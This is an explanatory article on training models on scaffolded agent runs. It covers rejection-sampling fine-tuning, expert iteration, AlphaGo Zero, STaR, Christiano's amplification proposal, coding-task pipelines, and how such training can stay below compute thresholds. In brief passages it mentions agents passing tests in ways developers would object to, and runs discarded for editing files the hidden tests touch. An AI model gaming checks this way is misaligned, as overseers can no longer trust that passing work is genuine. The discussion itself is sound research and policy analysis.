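# Distilling scaffolded agent trajectories back into model weights

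## What does it mean to train an agent's scaffolded work into a model?

Distilling agent trajectories into model weights improves an AI model by training it on records of work that a model did with the help of a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools. A developer has the model and scaffold attempt many tasks, keeps the records of successful attempts, and trains a model to produce the same steps. The trained model then has some of the abilities the scaffold added, even without the scaffold. Developers of coding models do this routinely. It matters for regulation because several laws and proposals identify potentially dangerous models by how much computation was used to train them, and this kind of training can use very little.

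A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To generate text, a computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate how probable each possible next token (a word or part of one) is. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training changes the weights to bring these probabilities closer to some target. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

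A language model outputs only text. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, finds the commands in that text, runs them on a computer, appends the results to the text and calls the model again. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, define a scaffold broadly as any algorithm that can call the model, including a program that only collects several answers and selects one. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold to carry out a task in several steps.

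### From a bug fix to a training example

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a program that stopped working after a new release of a library it depends on. The agent runs the program's tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release no longer contains. It replaces every use of that function with its apparent successor. A targeted test now passes, but the full set of tests shows that the change has broken something else. The agent undoes the change, writes a small piece of code that supports the new function without disturbing existing behaviour, and reruns the full set of tests, which all pass.

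The record of this attempt, including the wrong turn, is called a trajectory. It contains the task, the model's outputs, its tool calls and the computer's responses. The tests serve as the verifier, which determines whether an attempt succeeded. Tests that failed before the repair and pass after it show that the bug is gone, and tests that passed all along show that nothing else broke. The tests check only the final code, so a clumsy run that ends in a working program also passes.

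In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on the text of the trajectory. At each step *t*, the training program calculates *p*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*), the probability that the model would produce the recorded action *aₜ* given the history *hₜ*, which is the task and everything that has happened so far. It then adjusts the weights a little to reduce the sum −Σ log *p*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*), which shrinks as the recorded actions become more probable. The history includes test logs and file contents, but the sum leaves them out because the aim is to learn how to respond to an error message, not how to write one. With enough such examples, the model should become more likely to run the tests first and to undo a change that breaks something. These debugging habits may be useful in other programs, even though the patch itself is not.

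Developers usually train only on runs that the verifier accepted, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on an older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from Python projects. Before this training, the model solved 7.0 percent of the issues, according to an earlier measurement in the same scaffold. After training on 5,000 successful runs, it solved 30.9 percent. With 5,000 failed runs added to the training data, it solved 28.5 percent. Filtering out the failed runs therefore added only 2.4 percentage points, and most of the gain came from training on example runs at all.

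In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task several times without a recorded example, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent for very long programming jobs by first fine-tuning a model on accepted runs of a stronger one, Kimi K3, and then applying RL. The RL score was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise, plus a bonus for useful actions late in a run.

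In an industrial project reported in October 2026, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering LLMs*, set out to make a company's own coding model better at refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. The model has 92 billion weights and more than 100,000 users. They built 5,704 tasks from 306 Python projects, nearly all of them renaming jobs, and had another model, GLM 5.3, attempt each one inside a scaffold called OpenCode. It solved 4,889. They discarded garbled and repetitive records, which left 4,572 trajectories. SFT on these raised the company model's score on a refactoring test from 43 to 61 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks are not refactoring, rose from 62 to 67 percent. The improvement in fixing issues also appeared under three scaffolds that had not been used to record the runs, as one would expect if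 the improvement is in the weights.

### What can make an agent better

The developer could also improve the bug-fixing agent without changing the model's weights, by writing a better scaffold or letting the agent spend more computation on each bug.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a change of scaffold with the model's weights held fixed. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long debugging session fills that window with old logs. The modified scaffold shortened older tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. On 169 tasks with a small window, it raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a window more than ten times as large, the two scaffolds performed similarly, so the modified scaffold's gain came largely from compensating for the small window.

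How much scaffolds matter in general is disputed. The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that they matter a great deal. It reports, among other evidence, that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that almost all such comparisons rest on one run each. They tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed about 13 percent of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same agent. There were real exceptions in both directions. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another scaffold by 14 with a different one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for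 three open models, with the choice of scaffold explaining 0.3 percent of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model 2.7 percent.

These null results come from comparing one competent general-purpose scaffold with another. They provide little evidence about the difference between a scaffold and none, since a bare model cannot run a test, or about scaffolds built for a particular kind of work. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with one they had optimised for predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions. The optimised scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 31 to 56 percent without changing the model's weights. On a tool-use benchmark where GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 96 percent, the optimised scaffold lowered the score slightly.

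One simple way to use extra computation on a task is to try it again. The fine-tuned model of Slinko and colleagues solved 30.9 percent of its tasks on an average single attempt (its pass@1), while at least one of seven attempts succeeded on 45.8 percent (its pass@7). The additional successes are useful only if someone can tell the good attempts from the bad ones, which is again the verifier's job. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites estimates that ten times as much computation at the time of use often helps as much as three to ten times as much in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In practice, better scaffolds and more computation tend to arrive together. For example, one scaffold that Gai and colleagues studied arranges 85 calls to the model in a tree, so that later calls combine the solutions of earlier ones.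 Amplification is the common name for getting better results from fixed weights, whether through a better scaffold or more computation.

Only training changes a model's weights. If the scaffold is removed, or the budget is cut to a single attempt, the model is exactly what it was before. Luo and colleagues point out that agents can also keep notes, scripts and saved procedures from one task to the next, but these are stored in files outside the model, so someone who copies the weights does not get them. Distillation transfers the gains of amplification into the weights by training a model (the student) to reproduce the behaviour of another model or of a model plus scaffold (the teacher).

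### Whose runs the student copies

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a different, stronger model as the teacher, as did *Marathoner* in its fine-tuning stage. GLM 5.3 could already do what the company's model could not. This kind of training transfers an existing ability to a model that lacked it, and it can be cheap because someone else paid to train the teacher. A regulator would want to know whether the teacher's training should count toward the student's training total, and whether this method can bring a small model close to a large one in ability.

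A developer can also train a model on its own scaffolded runs, which is called self-distillation. Gai and colleagues did this in their experiments, where the student was the same size as the model inside the scaffold and often was that same model with further training. No stronger model is involved, so anything the teacher can do that the student can't comes from the scaffold, the verifier and the additional attempts. If the student learns to do those things, the developer can put the improved model back into the scaffold and repeat the process, a procedure known as expert iteration. An unsettling possibility is that a model's abilities might improve a lot this way without anyone doing a large training run. However, the model may not have the capacity to do alone what it previously needed 85 calls and a search procedure to do.

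Real projects combine the two. *Marathoner* first trained on a stronger model's runs and then used RL on its model's own runs, so one cannot credit the final result to either source alone.

### The question for compute rules

Regulators measure training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and a compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies or forbids the training. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds because models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can also estimate training compute before the model exists, and a cloud provider can check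 it without learning the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend using it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and some trained with a great deal may not be.

Building a scaffold normally falls outside these rules because it involves no training. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and RL. Its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting because they do not change the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined European, American and British instruments and found none that attached a duty to the computation used to run a model. One reason to count only training, according to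 Ord, is that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous objects, and a count that included scaffolds or computation at the time of use would depend on what each user was doing with the object.

Training on the scaffold's output, by contrast, changes the weights, so a rule on training covers it, but it can use very little compute. By the common estimate of six operations per weight per token, the fine-tuning that Ebrahimi and colleagues carried out (six passes over 72.5 million tokens) took at most about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about nine days on the single A100 above. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10²⁵, about forty thousand times as much. The estimate excludes the compute used to generate the runs with GLM 5.3, which not every rule would count. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore fine-tuning compute, partly because it was usually around 1 percent of pre-training compute. However,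 they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Suppose a rule limits training compute but not scaffolding. A developer improves the scaffold, runs a model in it, trains the model on the successful runs, and perhaps repeats the process. Can updates too small to trigger the rule give the model the capabilities that the rule was supposed to catch? By the standard in *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only as long as the models that people can train below it remain non-dangerous.

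The scaffolded agent already had the ability, and no rule counted it then either, so training it into the weights opens only partly a new gap in the rules. But once the ability is in the weights, using it takes less computation (Ye and colleagues' distilled model needed between 27 and 86 percent fewer tokens per task), anyone who copies the weights gets it, and the next scaffold starts with a better model. How much this matters depends on how much of the gain survives without the scaffold, whether further rounds add to it, and whether producing the runs takes so much computation that a rule that counted it would apply after all.

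## How does the loop of amplification and distillation work?

In each round, a developer runs a model on many tasks inside a scaffold or search that amplifies it, uses a verifier or a score to pick the better attempts, and trains the model on them. The trained model then goes back into the same scaffold or search for the next round. Since the model is now stronger, the amplified system should be stronger too and should produce better training examples.

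Researchers developed this procedure for board games in 2017 and applied it to language models a few years later. It is easiest to see working in games, because the rules determine who won.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the procedure as expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The teacher, called the expert, was Monte Carlo tree search, a program that plays out thousands of possible continuations and devotes more of them to the moves that have been winning. The student, called the apprentice, was a neural network that assigns a probability to each move without looking ahead.

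The network first learned to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 positions, it won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation had lost essentially no playing strength at that stage.

Then they used the network to guide the search by adding a bonus for moves that the network considered likely. The guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network made the search half as fast, but that mattered much less, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 percent. They could then repeat the process. The network played against itself to produce new positions, the guided search chose a move in each, and they trained a new network on those choices to guide the next search. Networks from late in training, playing without any search, comfortably beat the full search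 from earlier rounds. The final program, with search, won 75 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move.

According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of improvement depends on how much better the search plays than the network inside it, and on how closely the next network matches the search. A single round can add no more than the gap between search and network, so once the search stops improving on the network's own choices, the next network has no better moves to learn. Improving the search also doesn't help if the network is too small to imitate the search.

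### AlphaGo Zero

A few months later, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the algorithm, a form of expert iteration that they had developed independently.

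The network takes a board position *s* and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value *v* that estimates whether the current player will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that is new to the search. There the network supplies a fresh value estimate, and the program updates its statistics for every move along the path. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often earlier simulations took it, *N*(*s*) is the total of those counts in that position, and *c* is a constant. *Q* is the average value of the positions that those simulations reached. Early on, the search mostly tries moves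 that the network rates as likely. As a move's count rises, the second term shrinks, and the move keeps attracting simulations only if it leads to positions that look good.

The search doesn't change the network's weights. It improves on the network's first guess by comparing it with the network's estimates for positions several moves later, where the consequences of a mistake are easier to see. When the search ends, the share of simulations that went to each move becomes that move's new probability, *m*(*a*). These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own.

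The network then learns to predict the outcome of the search without running it. For each position from the recorded games, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *m*(*a*) log *P*(*s*, *a*),

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is +1 if the current player went on to win and −1 otherwise. The second term is the same kind of sum that a developer uses in SFT, except that the target is a spread of probabilities over moves instead of a single recorded action. The best player so far generated 25,000 games per iteration. A new network replaced it only after winning more than 55 percent of a 400-game match, with both sides using search.

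The strongest version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time. It reached 5,185 with search and five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without search. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and an older one that beat the European champion was rated 3,144, both with search.

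The network began with random weights and never saw a human game, so its entire rating of 3,055 came from the loop. Ord compares that rating to the level of a human professional. But the same network with search rated 2,130 points higher, which implies that the bare network would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against it. After forty days of distillation, the network was good at Go but still needed search to play at a superhuman level.

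AlphaGo Zero also had an advantage that most agents lack, because every game of self-play has a winner, even when both sides play at random, and so provides an outcome to learn from. Training can use the loser's moves too, because the search also chose those and they were usually better than the network's first guess. A coding agent that faces a bug far beyond its ability fails every time, so it produces no successful trajectory to learn from.

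### STaR and language models

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop in *STaR* to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before answering each of several thousand questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it, and used the improved model to write the next batch. To avoid overfitting, they restarted training from the original GPT-J in each round, so only the data carried over between rounds.

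The amplification here comes from the worked examples, letting the model reason before it answers, and giving it hints on the questions it got wrong, rather than from a search tree. To give a hint, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint from the training example, so that it looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

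On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6 percent with worked examples alone. The loop raised this to 68.8 percent, and to 72.5 percent with hints. Fine-tuning GPT-J directly on the answers, with no reasoning, gave 60.0 percent. A version of GPT-3 thirty times as large scored 73.0 percent when fine-tuned the same way. The gain from the loop was smaller on school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 3.1 to 10.7 percent.

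The paper's addition experiment shows more clearly how the loop can reach tasks that the model could rarely do at the start. Initially, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Practice on the sums it could do made the next length possible, which gave the loop its first correct examples of that length to train on.

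### Why training on successes works

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as in STaR, has a simple mathematical description. Take one task *x*. Let π₀(τ | *x*) be the probability that the old model produces the attempt τ, and let *R*(τ) be 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *R* over the old model's attempts, E[*R*], is its success rate, or pass@1. By Bayes' rule, the attempts that survive the filter have the distribution

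π₁(τ | *x*) = π₀(τ | *x*) · *R*(τ) / E[*R*].

The probability of every failed attempt drops to zero, and the probability of every successful one rises by the same factor. If the old model succeeded a fifth of the time, that factor is five.

SFT adjusts the weights to make the surviving attempts as probable as possible on average, and no distribution does this better than π₁. A perfectly fitted student is therefore the old model conditioned on success. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that this model is the closest to the original among all models that always answer correctly. Such a student would solve every task on which the old model had any chance. Real students do worse because the developer has only a limited sample of attempts, because one set of weights has to serve all tasks, and because the tasks that matter are usually new.

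The same formula explains the link with RL. At weights θ, the direction in which SFT moves the model is the average over surviving attempts of ∇ log π_θ(τ | *x*), which equals

E[*R*(τ) · ∇ log π_θ(τ | *x*)] / E[*R*],

with both averages now taken over all the old model's attempts. At the first step the student still is the old model, so π_θ equals π₀. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the numerator is then exactly the gradient of the success rate. The first step of SFT therefore goes in the same direction as a policy gradient, the basic update of RL, with a reward of 0 or 1. Zelikman and colleagues make this argument for STaR. The reward multiplies each failed attempt by zero, and discarding it has the same effect.

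After that first step, RL samples new attempts from the updated model, while SFT keeps training on the old recordings. Those recordings remain useful for a while. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that SFT on successes raises a lower bound on the success rate. The proof uses the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*, where *u* is the new model's probability divided by the old model's, so the bound is exact at the start and loosens as the new model moves away from the old one.

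Current RL is also more like this loop than its name suggests. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 amounts to repeatedly filtering the model's attempts and fitting the model to the successful ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about GRPO, a common RL method for language models, although GRPO also pushes the model away from its failed attempts.

Some of the computer's responses in an agent's trajectory are a matter of luck, so filtering for success selects lucky runs along with skilful ones. The student can copy only the skill. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of choosing between two slot machines that pay out 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. A player who picks at random wins half the time, and 50.5 percent of those wins come from the better machine. A student that imitates the wins will therefore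 choose the better machine 50.5 percent of the time, which raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better machine would give 0.505, so imitation closes one percent of the gap.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The relative gain is at least the variance of the success probability across the old model's possible actions, divided by the square of the mean success probability. This lower bound is 0.0001 in the slot-machine example. It should often be much larger for a coding agent, because choosing to rerun or skip the tests can decide whether the repair works.

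The formula also implies that applying the same filter again changes nothing once a student fits its data perfectly, because every attempt by that student already passes. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) derives this for any fixed rule that accepts or rejects each case outright. Further rounds can help only if something else changes or was incomplete. For example, the first student may have fitted its data imperfectly, the developer may add harder tasks, or skill from solved tasks may carry over to unsolved ones, as it did with addition. In expert iteration, the search also improved because each new network guided it better. A later section covers the evidence on whether language models keep improving over many rounds.

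### When the loop has something to learn from

Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks and a model that solves each of them with probability 0.2 on a single attempt. The scaffold only makes eight independent attempts at each task and uses a perfect verifier to pick a success. The chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the amplified system solves about 83 percent of the tasks. The 8,000 attempts yield about 1,600 successful runs across about 832 tasks.

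Suppose instead that the model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.4 and has no chance on the others. Its pass@1 is still 0.2. On the feasible half, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁸), so the amplified system solves only 49 percent of all the tasks. The developer again collects about 1,600 successful runs, but they all come from 492 tasks, and the impossible half contributes no training data.

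| | Every task at 0.2 | Half at 0.4, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 20% | 20% |
| pass@8 | 83% | 49% |
| Successful runs in 8,000 attempts | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Tasks with at least one success | about 832 | about 492 |
| Ceiling for a perfectly fitted student | 100% | 50% |

Average pass@1 and the number of successful runs are therefore poor guides to what the loop can add. The number of tasks the amplified system can solve at least occasionally is a better one. More attempts of the same kind will never help with the impossible half, where the chance of success is zero. For those tasks, the developer needs a better scaffold, a stronger teacher, hints like those in STaR, or easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, a smaller model than GPT-J, could not start the loop even on addition.

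Variety among the attempts matters for the same reason. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that common RL methods make models more accurate on a single attempt but concentrate them on a few kinds of solution. They measured coverage by pass@256 on formal mathematical proofs, where the only route to a hard theorem may be one the model rarely tries. A model with a higher pass@1 but less variety may supply fewer new successes to the next round.

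The example also assumed a perfect verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5 percent of failed runs, the split case yields about 320 bad examples alongside the 1,600 good ones. Of these, 120 come from the feasible tasks, where they are a small minority of the accepted runs. The other 200 come from the impossible tasks, where every accepted run is wrong. Verifier errors therefore do the most damage on the hardest tasks, which are the ones the developer most wants to add.

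STaR had a similar problem. On a question with five options, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time, and when it is, its bad reasoning enters the training data along with the correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied attempts to find more successes, but this consistently made the models worse because more of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning.

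A student network may be unable to match the search it learns from, even when the examples are good. In Hex, the first network matched the search it had copied, but Anthony and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari games in which the network fell well short of its search despite training on 800,000 moves. Even after training, AlphaGo Zero's network remained more than 2,000 Elo points below its own search.

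### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano proposed a version of the loop for tasks that have no verifier, with safety as the purpose. In his October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he described AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for a way of building AI that is both powerful and aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its overseers want. Standard RL needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. Following AlphaGo Zero's example, Christiano instead proposed finding a way to make a model more capable while keeping it aligned, training the model to imitate the more capable version, and repeating the process.

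Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) worked out this loop in detail in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person receives a difficult question, such as which of two designs for a transit system is better, and splits it into smaller ones about cost, usefulness and risk. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their answers into a verdict. The model then trains on the original question and the verdict, so that it learns to answer directly. With a better model to consult, the person can take on harder questions in the next round. If all goes well, the final model's answers approximate what a very large team of copies of that person would have concluded.

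According to Christiano and colleagues, the key difference from expert iteration is the lack of an external objective. The standard for a good answer comes only from how the person breaks up questions and weighs the replies, not from a program or score. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in the person's role. The models learned almost as fast as when they were trained on correct answers, but used roughly twice the computation per question. These results are evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside check, though the paper acknowledges that they don't show that people can break up messy real tasks in this way.

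Readers of Christiano's post raised two objections that still seem sound. One was that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which ties the network's estimates to reality, while a person consulting copies of a model has no equivalent check. Someone conceded in reply that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense. Another reader doubted that distillation is safe, because ordinary training on good examples doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the aims behind them.

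Developers of coding agents today mostly run the loop to gain capability, and they have an outside check, usually a set of tests. Nothing in the method preserves alignment. The formula for π₁ multiplies the probability of every accepted run by the same factor, including runs that passed the tests in a way the developer would have objected to. This use of the loop is closer to the case Christiano's post explicitly ruled out, tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world, than to the person with a team of assistants.

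Ord considers applying the capability version to general language models. A developer would let a model reason at length, train the next model to give the same final answers without the reasoning, and then let that model reason at length. Ord regards AlphaGo Zero as proof that this kind of repeated improvement is possible in principle, but doubts that it will carry over easily to language models. Progress might level off early, or each round might require a much larger model or take too long.

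## How do developers turn agent runs into training data?

Developers of coding agents have to build both the tasks and the checks for success themselves, because coding has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which define the game and determine who won. Building these is a large part of the work. After a model attempts the tasks, developers choose which runs to train a student model on. Many then add RL, or a stage in which a teacher model grades the student's own attempts.

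### Building tasks with a check attached

Developers usually start with the history of public software projects. On the website GitHub, programmers propose changes as pull requests, which typically contain a description, new code and new tests. For *Marathoner*, Zhang and colleagues collected 100,000 pull requests from 10,000 projects. They restored each project to its state just before the change, gave the agent the description as its instruction, and checked its work with the pull request's tests and the project's older tests. Half of the tasks came from changes with more than 1,000 lines of new code. To create even longer jobs, they joined random tasks in groups of five, and the agent had to complete all five to succeed.

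Many tasks built this way are faulty. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes three checks for a sound task: the untouched project must run, the new tests must expose the defect, and the original programmers' fix must make those tests pass. A project's stored history may also include the fix, so Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, deleted everything in the history after the starting point to prevent the agent from looking it up.

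The biggest obstacle is getting old software to run. Ludwig and colleagues gathered more than 180,000 tasks from existing collections, but only about 13,500 came with an environment where the code would run. Some tasks also have no useful tests. For phone apps, *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* describes a substitute for tests. The developers discarded runs whose code did not compile, opened the remaining apps on a device, and had another model compare screenshots with the request.

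### Running the teacher

Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can install software and run commands without affecting anything else. Zhang and colleagues left the sandboxes almost empty because they wanted the student to learn how to set up a project. Their teacher, Kimi K3, worked on 53,000 tasks, 3,000 of them the joined kind, and typically needed hours to solve one.

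They ran it in three scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. A student that sees only one scaffold may learn that scaffold's tool names and formats along with the general skill. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on runs from a single scaffold, SWE-agent. In Claude Code, the model finished its edits and then tried to call a "submit" tool that Claude Code does not have. In *Marathoner*, using several scaffolds to generate the runs raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 51.3 to 53.7 percent. That is a gain of about two tasks, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

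Kimi K3 produced 40,820 successful runs, with 14,159 in Claude Code, 13,583 in Codex and 13,078 in OpenClaw. If it attempted each task once per scaffold, about a quarter of its 159,000 attempts succeeded. The counts for the three scaffolds are close, which fits Liu and Han's finding that competent general-purpose scaffolds differ little.

### How strict does the check have to be?

Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that passed every test. This rule also removes tasks that no run solved, so the remaining tasks are known to be solvable. But it discards about three quarters of some very long runs, and it requires tests and a working environment for every project.

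Shen and colleagues dropped both requirements. They pointed a teacher at a randomly chosen function in a project and told it that the function had a certain type of bug, whether or not it did. The teacher made some change, and then wrote a description of that change in the style of a pull request. In a second run, the teacher saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. The check is the share of lines in the first version that reappear in the second:

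*r* = (lines of the first change that are also in the second) / (lines of the first change).

Nobody runs tests. The change might not be an improvement, but the run still shows an agent navigating a project and turning a request into edits.

Shen and colleagues then trained students on data filtered at different values of *r*, including no filter. With up to 7,400 runs, they found no significant difference between the students. They trained their strongest model on about 25,000 second runs without applying a threshold. They attribute the early gains to learning to navigate code and carry out instructions. They suggest that correctness may start to matter once a model has mastered those skills, but they could not test this at their scale.

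Their starting model, Qwen 3-32B, solved 24.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified. After training on runs by GLM-4.6, it solved 49.5 percent with a context window of 32,000 tokens, and 54.2 percent with twice that. The teacher solved 60.8 percent with the smaller window. With a weaker and cheaper teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, Shen and colleagues measured how the score rose with spending:

| Runs used for training | Total cost | SWE-bench Verified |
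|---|---|---|
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

If the developer rents chips at $2 an hour and runs the teacher on them, each run costs about 13 cents to generate and 6 cents to train on.

*SERA* is best known for two cost comparisons. SkyRL-Agent, which used RL on the same starting model, reached 39.4 percent for $9,202. A curve fitted to *SERA*'s results predicts the same score for $352, or 26 times less. SWE-smith, an earlier method that plants bugs in working code and checks the repairs with tests, reached 32.6 percent for $3,395. The curve predicts that score for $60, or 57 times less.

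The figure of 26 agrees well with the measured points, but *SERA* had a teacher that already solved 50.5 percent of the benchmark, while SkyRL-Agent had none. The $352 does not include the cost of training that teacher. The figure of 57 is less reliable, because SWE-smith's 32.6 percent came from an older starting model, Qwen 2.5-32B, and from runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52 cents each. When Shen and colleagues used the same starting model, teacher and number of runs for both methods, *SERA* still led by 30.0 percent to 25.3, but much of the factor of 57 must come from the change of models.

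Imitating a stronger model is cheap and does not need careful checking at first. But Shen and colleagues say that a student is mostly limited by its teacher, and that RL may be the only way forward for a developer whose model is already the best. They found that training on 8,000 runs from a single project, Django, for about $1,300, brought a student level with its teacher on that project (52.2 percent for the student, 51.2 for the teacher). The difference is within the noise, and the teacher was ahead again with a larger context window.

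In *SERA*, Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's written reasoning from 4,200 runs and kept only its tool calls. The student's score fell from 41 to 23 percent, slightly below the untrained model. Companies that hide their models' full reasoning from customers therefore make those models much worse teachers for anyone trying to copy them, although this test used only one training run without the reasoning.

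### Training without running code

Ludwig and colleagues used real programming tasks but did not run the code for most of them. For those tasks, their teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, could read and edit files but could not execute the project or its tests, so it had to find the bug by reading. Strong models can do this fairly well. The same teacher solved 59.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified without running code and 69.6 percent when it could run code. The runs without execution were about 40 percent shorter because they contained no test logs or repeated debugging.

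Without tests to judge the result, Ludwig and colleagues filtered runs by the agent's behavior. They discarded the 35 percent of runs in which the agent tried to execute code anyway. They also dropped runs that changed nothing, hit the step limit, edited files that the hidden tests would touch, or repeatedly misused the editing tool. Of more than a million runs, they kept 300,000, which covered 150,000 tasks.

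They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on these runs, and then on about 13,000 runs in which the teacher could execute code. The short second stage taught the students to test their work. The 7-billion-weight student solved 46.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified after the first stage and 52.7 percent after the second. The 32-billion-weight student finished at 62.2 percent. Slinko and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder model on 5,000 successful runs and reached about 31 percent. A larger and more varied collection therefore seems to compensate for much of the missing verification, though the comparison is rough because the teachers and scaffolds also differed.

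In the second stage, Ludwig and colleagues had tests available but kept the runs that failed them, to avoid shrinking an already small set.

### Using failed runs

Failed runs can also be useful training data. When Slinko and colleagues trained a model only on 5,000 failed runs, it did almost as well as when trained on 5,000 successful ones, scoring about 28.5 percent against 30.9 percent. A failed run can contain dozens of sensible steps and one bad edit. In a sample they checked by hand, at most 24 percent of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

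Their method, step rejection fine-tuning, tries to keep the sensible steps and leave out the bad ones. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reads each failed run and labels every step. The training program gives harmful steps a weight of zero:

−Σ *wₜ* log *p*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*), with *wₜ* = 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other.

Developers already use this technique, called masking, to exclude tool output from the loss. A masked step still appears in the history *hₜ* of later steps. The student therefore sees the wrong edit and learns how to respond to it, without becoming more likely to make that edit.

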